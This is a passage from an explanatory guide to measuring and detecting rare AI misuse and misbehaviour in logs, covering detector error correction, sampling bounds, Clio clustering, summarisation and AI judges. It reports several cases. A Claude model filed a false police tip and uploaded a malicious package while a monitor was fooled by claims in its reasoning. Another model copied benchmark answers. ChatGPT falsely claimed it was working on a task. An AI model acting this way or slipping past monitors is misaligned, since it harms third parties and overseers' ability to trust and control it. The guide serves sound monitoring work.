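In an example from outside AI safety, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that were already labelled, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (r = 87.1%) and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others (f = 3.2%). If a detector with these rates flags 10% of a large collection, the corrected rate is (10 − 3.2) / (87.1 − 3.2), or 8.1%. If it flags 5%, the corrected rate is 2.1%. If it flags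 3%, the result is negative, and the paper's rule is to report zero.

There may still be cases when the result here is zero, because the 3.2% false-positive rate rests on just three errors. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. Across that range, a flagged rate of 5% could mean a true rate of about 5% or none at all. To account for this uncertainty, the paper repeated the calculation 10,000 times, varying r and f at random within their likely error. Each time it also redrew the set of papers, because comments on the same paper aren't independent. A team studying transcripts would redraw users for the same reason.

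The correction fails for the problem in the running example. The classifier flags 1.0089% of conversations, and with r = 90% and f = 1%, the formula gives the correct rate of 0.0089 / 89, or 1 in 10,000. But if the team had measured f as 0.99%, the formula would give more than twice the true rate, and at 1.01% it would give a negative rate. To measure f precisely enough to get the base rate within about 10%, the team would need to label roughly 100 million harmless transcripts.

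An error in recall affects the estimate much less. Using a recall of 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate by only about 13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes building the calibration set adaptively, which shortens the confidence interval. When the problem is rare, nearly all the labelling should go to harmless examples.

The formula also fails if the detector is barely better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that r must be larger than f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable well before the two are equal, because dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error.

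A judge with low recall can greatly understate even a common problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found recall of only about 20% for AI judges reviewing agents that handle transactions over several turns. If such a judge reports a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. The paper treats this estimate as an order of magnitude only, because it measured recall over patterns of failure rather than single turns.

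The detector's error rates also have to be the same in the calibration set and in the traffic. A detector tested on English conversations may make far more mistakes in Turkish. After a new model launches, the old error rates remain usable only if the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's replies.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method called PPI++, which doesn't need r or f. People label a random sample of the current traffic, and the detector scores both that sample and everything else. Then

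true rate = rate that people found in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

where λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as stable as possible. Suppose people find problems in 2% of the sample, and the detector flags 3% of the sample but 3.5% of all traffic. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 2.3%. This works well for common problems. For a 1-in-10,000 problem, a labelled sample of 2,000 would probably contain no cases, and the estimate would have almost nothing to rest on.

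For rare problems, it is better to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. In the reweighting example, reviewers found nine real cases among 1,000 flags, which implies about 900 correctly flagged conversations a day. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,700, but the estimate no longer depends on the detector's false-positive rate because reviewers have removed the false alarms. The number of cases the detector missed is still unknown.

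### What it means to find nothing

If a team reads n random transcripts and finds no problem, the true rate is probably below 3/n. This is the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n transcripts are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for small p the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean transcripts put the 95% upper bound at 1 in 100, and 3,000 put it at 1 in 1,000.

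By the same calculation, a team has to read about 30,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 problem. Reading 10,000 gives only a 63% chance.

In the running example, the classifier leaves about 9.9 million conversations a day unflagged. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of these and find no missed cases. The upper bound on the rate of missed cases is then 1 in 1,000, so there could still be about 9,900 of them. Since the classifier caught 900, the audit shows only that its recall is at least about 8% (900 out of 10,800).

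In this example, the classifier misses 100 cases a day, its true recall is 90%, and the audit would come back clean 97% of the time. If the classifier missed 1,000 cases a day, more than it catches, the audit would still come back clean about 74% of the time. The table gives the recall that larger audits would prove, again assuming that reviewers find nothing.

| Unflagged transcripts read | Missed cases still possible | Recall proved |
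|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 33,000 | 900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | about 300 | 75% |
| 297,000 | 100 | 90% |

A classifier with exactly 90% recall is unlikely to produce the result in the last row. It misses 100 cases a day, so reviewers would expect to find about three of them in 297,000 transcripts and would find none only 5% of the time. Showing 90% recall this way requires either a better classifier or an even larger audit.

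A team can reach these numbers by reading 3,000 conversations a day for several weeks and pooling the results. This assumes the traffic and the detector stay the same over that period, but the rates Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT often shifted from week to week.

Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the estimate. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts as a problem, an audit of 3,000 will produce about three false finds, which would suggest 9,900 missed cases a day when there may be almost none. Every find in an audit this small deserves a second reader, because each one represents about 3,300 unread conversations.

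Using an AI judge makes large audits practical but weakens the bound. If the judge recognises only a share r of real cases and flags none of n conversations, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(nr). With 20% recall, 30,000 reads by the judge give the same bound as 6,000 by a perfect reader. *Catching One in Five* includes a dataset on which the judge flagged nothing, and concludes that no reweighting can recover the true rate in that case. A team can still calculate a bound, but only if it has measured the judge's recall on the same kind of traffic, and recall on that dataset may have been close to zero.

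### Narrowing the estimate of missed cases

Reading transcripts that scored just below the threshold finds missed cases much faster than reading transcripts at random. In the reweighting example, reviewers found four real cases among 5,000 such transcripts, which implies about 80 missed cases in that score band, or roughly 20 to 200 after allowing for chance. A random audit of the same size would probably have found none.

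About 1 in 112 flagged transcripts is a real case, compared with 1 in 1,250 just below the threshold, an elevenfold drop. If the share kept falling by the same factor in each further band of 100,000 transcripts, there would be about 88 missed cases in total and recall would be about 91%.

That figure depends on an assumption that may well be false. Near misses score just under the threshold, but a case in a language the detector handles badly, or a new kind of fraud, may score close to zero. The strict bound barely changes, because finding no cases in the 3,000 transcripts sampled from the bottom band is still consistent with as many as about 9,800 missed cases there.

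A second detector can find some of the cases the first one misses, provided it works differently. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch has marks. Similarly, the team can check how many of the real cases found by detector B were also flagged by detector A. If B finds 500 real cases and A flagged 450 of them, A's recall is about 90%. If A finds 900 real cases in all, the total is about 900 × 500 / 450, or 1,000.

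Reviewers can estimate A's recall without confirming every case. If B's flags are real as often as A's, about 1 in 112, reviewers would need to read about 5,600 of them to find 50 real cases. If A had also flagged 45 of those 50, its recall would probably be between 78% and 97%. A random audit would need well over 100,000 clean transcripts to support the same conclusion.

This estimate assumes that detectors A and B miss cases independently of each other. Suppose there are 1,000 obvious cases a day and 1,000 disguised ones, and each detector catches 90% of the obvious cases and none of the disguised ones. A will flag 90% of the cases B finds, so its recall will look like 90% when it is really 45%. Two classifiers built on the same model and trained on similar examples could easily miss the same cases in this way. If B instead specialises in cases that A handles badly, A's recall will look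 lower than it is.

Anthropic found a weakness of this kind when it tested its monitors on three of the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests. One new set of monitors, which reads the model's chain of thought, would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. The chain of thought contained repeated claims that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated them as true. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. A second detector that sees only the model's actions would not be affected by claims in the reasoning, so it would be a better check on a monitor that reads the reasoning.

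User reports can serve as the second detector. People notice problems that no classifier looks for, such as deleted files or a message sent to the wrong person. But user reports miss many others. A fraudster won't report a successful fraud, and a user who believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it. When an agent acts on an outside website, the person affected may not know that an AI was involved.

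### The false tip in Philadelphia

Neither side noticed the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the test instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, typing in personal data or making any destructive submission, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a perpetrator.

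The police department's email system marked the tip as spam, so no officer read it and nobody complained. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard from the company on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains how the tip came to light. Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests. It left scenarios it considered lower-risk, including the one with random web pages, until last.

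Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's tests and its staff's use of Claude. They fall into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says those found so far had minimal real-world impact. It presents them as examples, so they don't show how often Claude does such things.

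Two other searches that summer were aimed at different problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes automated monitors that checked recent tests of unreleased models for sandbox escapes and sandbox setup faults. Haiku 4.5 had already been released, and because its task required it to visit real websites, the tip was neither an escape nor a setup fault. The scan of 481 million transcripts covered many tests outside cybersecurity, but its conclusion was that no other case was as severe as the break-ins. A false tip that Anthropic regards as much milder doesn't contradict that.

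Reviewing the most dangerous tests first was reasonable, but the less dangerous ones went unchecked for weeks. With a stratified sample, reviewers would have read some transcripts from each kind of test early on, though they probably wouldn't have found this one. If only one of a test's 10,000 runs goes wrong, reading 300 at random gives a 3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires reading 9,500. The rule of three puts an upper limit on how common a problem is, but a serious case can remain in the logs even when the rate is very low.

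A targeted search would have been more promising. When an agent submits a form, the transcript normally records it, so software can list every submission and people can read the ones that went to government websites. Such a list might have revealed a wider pattern, because according to Novaknown, Claude also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had found the May application or the July tip promptly, Anthropic might have prevented the 19 in August.

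Anthropic ended the random-page test on the day it found the tip, and later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new tooling blocked every disclosed case in Anthropic's tests. The rule of three also applies to that result. If there were 20 cases, a tool that caught all of them could still miss about 14% of similar ones, even if the 20 were a random sample of everything that had gone wrong. But they were the cases Anthropic had found, so the tool could miss an even larger share of the rest.

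## Grouping conversations to find patterns

A targeted search, such as listing every form an agent submitted, works only when someone already knows what to look for, so clustering is useful for finding unexpected problems. Software can name each cluster, and a person can browse the names. A name like "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" can reveal a problem even if nobody has built a classifier for it.

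The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights.

### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose a wool shop owner in Leeds asks Claude for thirty search keywords for a web page about sock yarn, then ten more. Tamkin and colleagues describe each step Clio, using 2024 models, would apply to this conversation.

The first step extracts attributes, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary code counts the messages. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, identifies other attributes, such as the conversation's language. It also summarizes what the user is asking for in at most two sentences, without names or places. Here the summary might say that the user wants search keywords for a yarn retailer's web page, leaving out Leeds and the shop's name.

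Another model turns that answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, so the yarn request ends up close to a request for keywords for a plumber's website. The question determines what counts as similar. If the question had been about the user's hobbies, the same conversation might have ended up near conversations about knitting patterns.

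Clio then groups the embeddings with a standard algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. This process reduces

total spread = sum of (distance from each conversation to its cluster's centre)²

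For a large sample, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming its own cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from similar ones. The wool shop's cluster might be called "Generate search engine keywords for small business websites".

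Thousands of names are still too many to browse, so Claude builds a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time and proposes broader categories for them. It then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the best fit, and renames the categories to match their contents. A three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has about 100 in the middle. The keyword cluster might belong to "Improve websites' search rankings", which belongs to "Develop digital marketing content".

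Finally, analysts explore the result as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can colour the clusters by another facet, such as language, or by growth rate. In research use, they see only cluster names, descriptions and totals, and Clio drops clusters with too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes attacks on these privacy protections. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the account minimum and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

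### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest for Georgian, at 92.7%.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers think Claude's evasiveness probably affected how it wrote and analyzed these conversations. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Even so, Clio did worse on the kind of material a safety team cares about most. Both sets averaged about a thousand conversations per topic, so the test can't show whether Clio would find a topic with only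 five conversations.

People also checked the individual steps on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

A run on 100,000 conversations was estimated to cost $48.81. Of that, $45.00 was for writing a short summary of each conversation, $3.75 for naming the clusters and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. At those prices, clustering all 10 million daily conversations in the running example would cost about $4,900 a day. The estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Summarising a 100,000-token agent session would cost over 50 times as much as summarising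 an average conversation.

These figures are based on 2024 models and prices. The main steps are still the same, but people outside Anthropic now use the system too. In a spring 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The teams received clusters and totals, but not the conversations themselves.

The pilot also led Anthropic to publish more detailed warnings about the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. The original paper did not validate answers to questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. A safety team may well want to ask both kinds of question, but it can't assume the answers would be 94% accurate.

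### Networks, launches and elections

The wool shop's request could easily end up in the same cluster as the keyword spam that Anthropic found in late September 2024, so staff have to examine the accounts behind a cluster before acting on it. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic enforcement action based only on Clio's clusters.

Clio also found a large group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't generally close an account over one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. In another case, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these schemes because of how their prompts were formatted, but Clio grouped the conversations because it compares the meaning of summaries.

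Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects new problems but can't predict what they will be. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. Staff used the clusters to refine the safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules.

Before the US elections that November, Anthropic used a model to pick out conversations that related, even loosely, to US politics or voting. Clio then clustered those conversations. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff looked more closely at others, often by running Clio again, and sometimes removed accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

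Like stratified sampling, filtering before clustering gives a team far more relevant conversations than a random sample of the same size. But a model has to read every conversation to filter them, and any it wrongly excludes won't be clustered.

Tamkin and colleagues describe cases where clustering found coordinated abuse, but they don't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless or how many schemes Clio missed.

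### A map of classifier errors

A team can also use clusters to find where its classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 500,000 random Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). The researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

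The correlation was r = 0.71, where 1 would mean that all the clusters fell on a rising straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so a straight line through the concern scores would account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. The clusters far from that line are the ones to investigate:

| | Classifiers flag few conversations | Classifiers flag many conversations |
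|---|---|---|
| **High concern score** | Possible misses, such as requests for explicit content | Agreement, such as "ethically unconstrained" role-play |
| **Low concern score** | Agreement, such as legal discussions | Possible false alarms, such as choosing a profile picture |

The false alarms included the résumés, the Dungeons & Dragons statistics, and programming questions about security, networking and web scraping. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. A missed flag doesn't mean the user got what they asked for, because Claude may have refused.

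A map like this helps with the base-rate problem because it lets a team correct many false alarms at once. The classifier in the running example produces 99,990 false flags a day. If ten harmless clusters accounted for half of them, and the team retrained the classifier to ignore those clusters without losing any real cases, precision would double from 0.9% to about 1.8%. That is still low, but reviewers would have about 50,000 fewer flags to check each day.

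The method assumes the concern score is correct. When people rated 200 conversations on the same scale, their ranking agreed well but not perfectly with Claude's (a rank correlation of 0.84). If the concern score and the classifiers both miss a problem, the cluster looks harmless. Averaging can also hide individual cases. If 999 conversations in a cluster score 1 and one scores 5, the average is 1.004.

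### Summarising the summaries of agent sessions

A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but someone who makes the same request thousands of times may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each request looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that scores one request at a time can't distinguish them.

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method Anthropic developed for this problem. A model first reduces each interaction, which can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, to a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world results. A second summary then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and includes a breakdown of the account's activity, an analysis of possible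 harms and citations of typical interactions.

For example, 300 sessions of 100,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, far too much for a model to read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each come to only 90,000 tokens. A model can read those together and notice that all 300 sessions include a click on the same advertisement.

The summariser also assigns a harm level, which determines whether a person reviews the account. The reviewer reads the overall summary first. If it suggests a violation, they check the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because if the summary is wrong, the interactions it cites may also be unrepresentative.

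The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is clearly harmful. The broader instruction is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour it found in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. At that rate, an account with 300 interactions would have about 12 inaccurate summaries. These errors matter little for a click farm, where the pattern repeats hundreds of times, but much more if the only harmful interaction is among the 12, because the second stage can't recover what the first left out. Sumers and colleagues tuned the final harm ratings against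 human judgments but don't report the resulting precision or recall.

Hierarchical summarisation usually covers one account in depth, while Clio covers many accounts. A network that spreads its work thinly over 500 accounts may look harmless in each account's summary but form an obvious cluster. Anthropic uses both methods for this reason.

### Later clustering tools

Anthropic has not released Clio's code, but *Kura* is an open-source reproduction. Other tools from 2025 and 2026 change what gets grouped or how a reviewer chooses which groups to look at.

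*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that adds a mathematical privacy guarantee. To provide this guarantee, the system adds random noise to the clustering and skips clusters that appear too small. A model then writes each cluster's description from a few keywords on a fixed list, without access to the conversations at that stage. With a list of about 200 keywords, a new kind of fraud could easily get a description too vague to attract attention.

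Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster and starts every run from scratch. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oracle system that addresses both weaknesses. The system split 90,048 support chats into about 148,200 separate concerns. When a new concern arrives, the software finds the five closest existing clusters and a language model picks the best match. Concerns that match nothing wait in a pool until at least ten similar ones can form a new cluster. Because clusters last from day to day, a team can watch one grow. However, nine similar reports of a serious problem would stay in the pool, so a safety team would need someone to read the unmatched concerns.

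Pattnayak and colleagues also report that their method separated clusters much better than k-means, scoring 0.72 against 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Their method compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions with UMAP, then runs HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and can leave isolated points out. HDBSCAN alone scored only 0.34, so most of the gain came from adding UMAP. The score measures how well the groups separate, so it is weak evidence that they would help anyone find abuse. The system has been used only on English-language support chats, and nobody tested it on safety problems.

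Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing agent transcripts, starts with the investigator's question. For example, a model might check every transcript for attempts to open files that don't exist, and then cluster the attempts by cause. This keeps irrelevant topics out of the clusters, but someone has to think of the question first.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, avoid that requirement by comparing groups of agents. Their software summarises each action an agent takes, such as running a command, and places similar actions near each other on a map. For each point on the map, it calculates

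difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A high value means that one group does something far more than the others. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tests. A company could compare a new model with the previous one this way.

On a coding test called Commit0, the map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was unusually interested in the history of the code it was supposed to write. It was copying the answers from there. Once the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Nobody had previously known about this loophole. Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered cheating that was already known on two other tests, and counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case:

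| Test | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 87 | 29 |

HDBSCAN did worse even with the best settings chosen for each test. It ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters, so a one-off oddity could rank as high as a repeated pattern. Hodoscope prioritises behaviour that is common in one group and uncommon elsewhere.

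The savings may be much smaller on ordinary traffic. Cheating made up 1.1% of the actions on ImpossibleBench, over a hundred times the 1-in-10,000 rate in the running example. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in only a few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. Comparing groups also loses its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often, as two models might if they learned the same bad habit.

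### Misleading labels and missing clusters

A cluster's name may sound much worse than the conversations in it. In Clio's instructions, categories describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", which helps reviewers notice real harm but also exaggerates minor problems. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

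The researcher's question can make this worse. If the question is what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in all of them, and the clusters will make it look as if something always goes wrong. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. During the pilot, Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic.

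Cluster sizes are also a poor measure of how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, although each gets only one cluster. A conversation that moves from a cake recipe to poisoning a relative could be grouped under baking. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have a million whose cluster name may leave out at least one topic.

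Single extreme cases are the hardest to find. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding one example of extreme misuse. In the running example, a run on 100,000 conversations would include about ten with a real problem. If those ten are about different subjects and the average cluster has 100 conversations, each would typically be grouped with 99 harmless ones and share their label. k-means assigns every conversation to the nearest cluster, even one unlike any other.

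Finding no suspicious cluster is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A network that has 300 conversations a day would contribute only about three to that run, too few to stand out. Clustering the whole day's traffic would include all 300, but the network could still go unnoticed by giving each account a different cover story, so the summaries no longer resemble each other.

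## Finding single unusual conversations with AI judges

An AI judge reads one conversation at a time, so it is more likely than clustering to find a single dangerous one. How well this works depends on what the team asks the judge and how the team chooses the conversations for it to read.

### Asking what went wrong

A classifier checks a transcript for something specified in advance, such as a request for help with a fraud, while an open-ended judge looks for anything that went wrong. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a test for search systems, includes a short prompt that instructs a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to look for four common failures, such as silently ignoring part of an instruction, and then for any other systematic departure from the user's request. The model gives each failure a short label and a one-sentence description, or returns nothing if it finds none. Keyword search can't replace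 this kind of judge, because a reply that ignores an instruction doesn't contain any particular word to search for.

A broad question still works only if the judge can identify why something is wrong. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a coding agent that had looked up the correct answer in a project's history instead of working it out. The judge called this "a routine investigation step". It identified the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report of the problem.

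### OpenAI's sentiment study

Sheahan's study, which OpenAI published in early 2026, used people's reactions to search for problems with ChatGPT. The idea is that when ChatGPT lets people down, their messages often show it, even if they don't complain or don't know what went wrong. OpenAI's reasoning models read past conversations from users whose settings allowed this, and looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The models then checked whether something ChatGPT did might explain the change, and supported each diagnosis with quotations. Finally, they clustered the diagnoses to find recurring problems.

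In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do so. The user waited for hours, became frustrated and asked it to go faster. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it couldn't do the work. The judge inferred from these contradictions that the promises had been false from the start.

In another conversation, a user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT supplied increasingly aggressive tactics. The girl was most at risk but wasn't part of the conversation. The judge found it because the user grew anxious about whether she would reply, and couldn't have used this cue if the user had stayed cheerful.

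Other findings were much milder, such as a conversation in which ChatGPT kept ending its replies with the same unnecessary question. Overall, conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The clusters also reproduced known differences between models. For example, GPT-5 had more problems with its tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This is a useful check on the method, but these problems are common, so it doesn't show that the method finds rare ones.

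The judges scored each problem's severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). OpenAI uses a 0 to 4 scale for its coding agents. Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5's severity scores were closest to those of human experts, followed by o3 and then o1. Giving a judge more time to think also helped, but less than the choice of model did. Accurate scores matter if a team uses them to order its review queue.

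The more capable judges also had higher F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A judge with 80% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.62. The improvement from o1 to GPT-5 came from better recall.

F1 also depends on how common problems are in the test, and Sheahan's test deliberately contained more of them than ordinary traffic does. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would score 0.94 on a test in which half the transcripts had a problem. In the running example, where 1 in 10,000 transcripts has a problem, it would score 0.02. So a team can use F1 scores to help choose between judges, but not to predict how many flags in the review queue will be real.

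### How much a doubled likelihood helps

Let s be the share of conversations with a cue, and let R be how many times as likely they are to contain a problem as conversations without it. Then

share of all cases that have the cue = Rs / (Rs + 1 − s)

Suppose sentiment worsens in 5% of conversations (Sheahan doesn't give the real share). On the service with 10 million conversations and 1,000 real cases a day, that would be 500,000 conversations a day. The table shows how many of the 1,000 cases would be in those conversations for different values of R.

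| Times as likely to contain a problem | Real cases among the 500,000 | Chance that one of them is a real case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a useless cue) | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 95 | 1 in 5,250 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 345 | 1 in 1,450 | 34% |
| 100 | 840 | 1 in 595 | 84% |

If the likelihood is doubled, a judge that read only these conversations would never see nine-tenths of the real cases. Even if it recognised the other 95 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless conversations, it would produce about 5,000 false flags.

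A cue that doubles the likelihood of a problem is more useful when the problem is common. If 5% of other conversations break the Model Spec in some way, about 10% of those with worsening sentiment do, so a judge needs to read about ten of them per violation instead of twenty. But Sheahan's figure covers every kind of violation, including minor ones. Worsening sentiment could be a much stronger or weaker cue for the few dangerous ones.

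The user's reaction can also reveal a mistake that nothing else in the transcript shows. The request that led to the Excel macro deleting a user's data was ambiguous, but this became obvious only when the user came back to complain. A judge that had read only the request and the code could easily have found nothing wrong with either.

### Other ways to choose conversations

A team could instead send the judge the conversations that look least like the rest. Zhong and colleagues tested a version of this on agent actions, picking each new action to be as different as possible from those already chosen. On their three tests, a reviewer would have needed to read 11, 149 and 40 actions on average to reach the first confirmed case of cheating, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. The results varied widely between runs, but picking actions only for being different clearly gave no advantage.

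*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that standard methods for spotting outliers reached an F1 of at most 0.69 on agents' plans. Flagging every plan would score 0.67 on a test where half the plans were faulty.

A model can find unusual sequences of tool calls better if it has learned what normal ones look like. Advani trained a small model to check whether each plan suits its task and its steps are in a sensible order. It scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on balanced tests and ran at least 17 times faster than AI judges. But unusual sequences are often just clumsy. *TrajAD* (2026) lists common anomalies such as endless loops, invalid tool settings and redundant steps, most of which waste time without endangering anyone.

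False positives can also be common. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. At that rate, the service in the running example would get about 6.7 million false flags a day. A targeted search, such as one for submitted forms, is likely to be more productive than a search for rare actions.

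Low confidence in the assistant's replies is another possible cue, but the evidence on it is indirect and mostly discouraging. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations. One of the most common failures was what they call the confidence trap, in which the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. A search for hesitant replies would miss all of these. It may also find little in newer models' replies. When Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 2,000 of the original prompts, the number of replies with empty hedging fell from 84 to 3.

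User reports are a stronger sign that something is wrong, but they are incomplete. When OpenAI compared employees' reports about its internal coding agents with its automated monitor's alerts, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported and others that nobody had reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 of tens of millions of sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of those came from deliberate tests.

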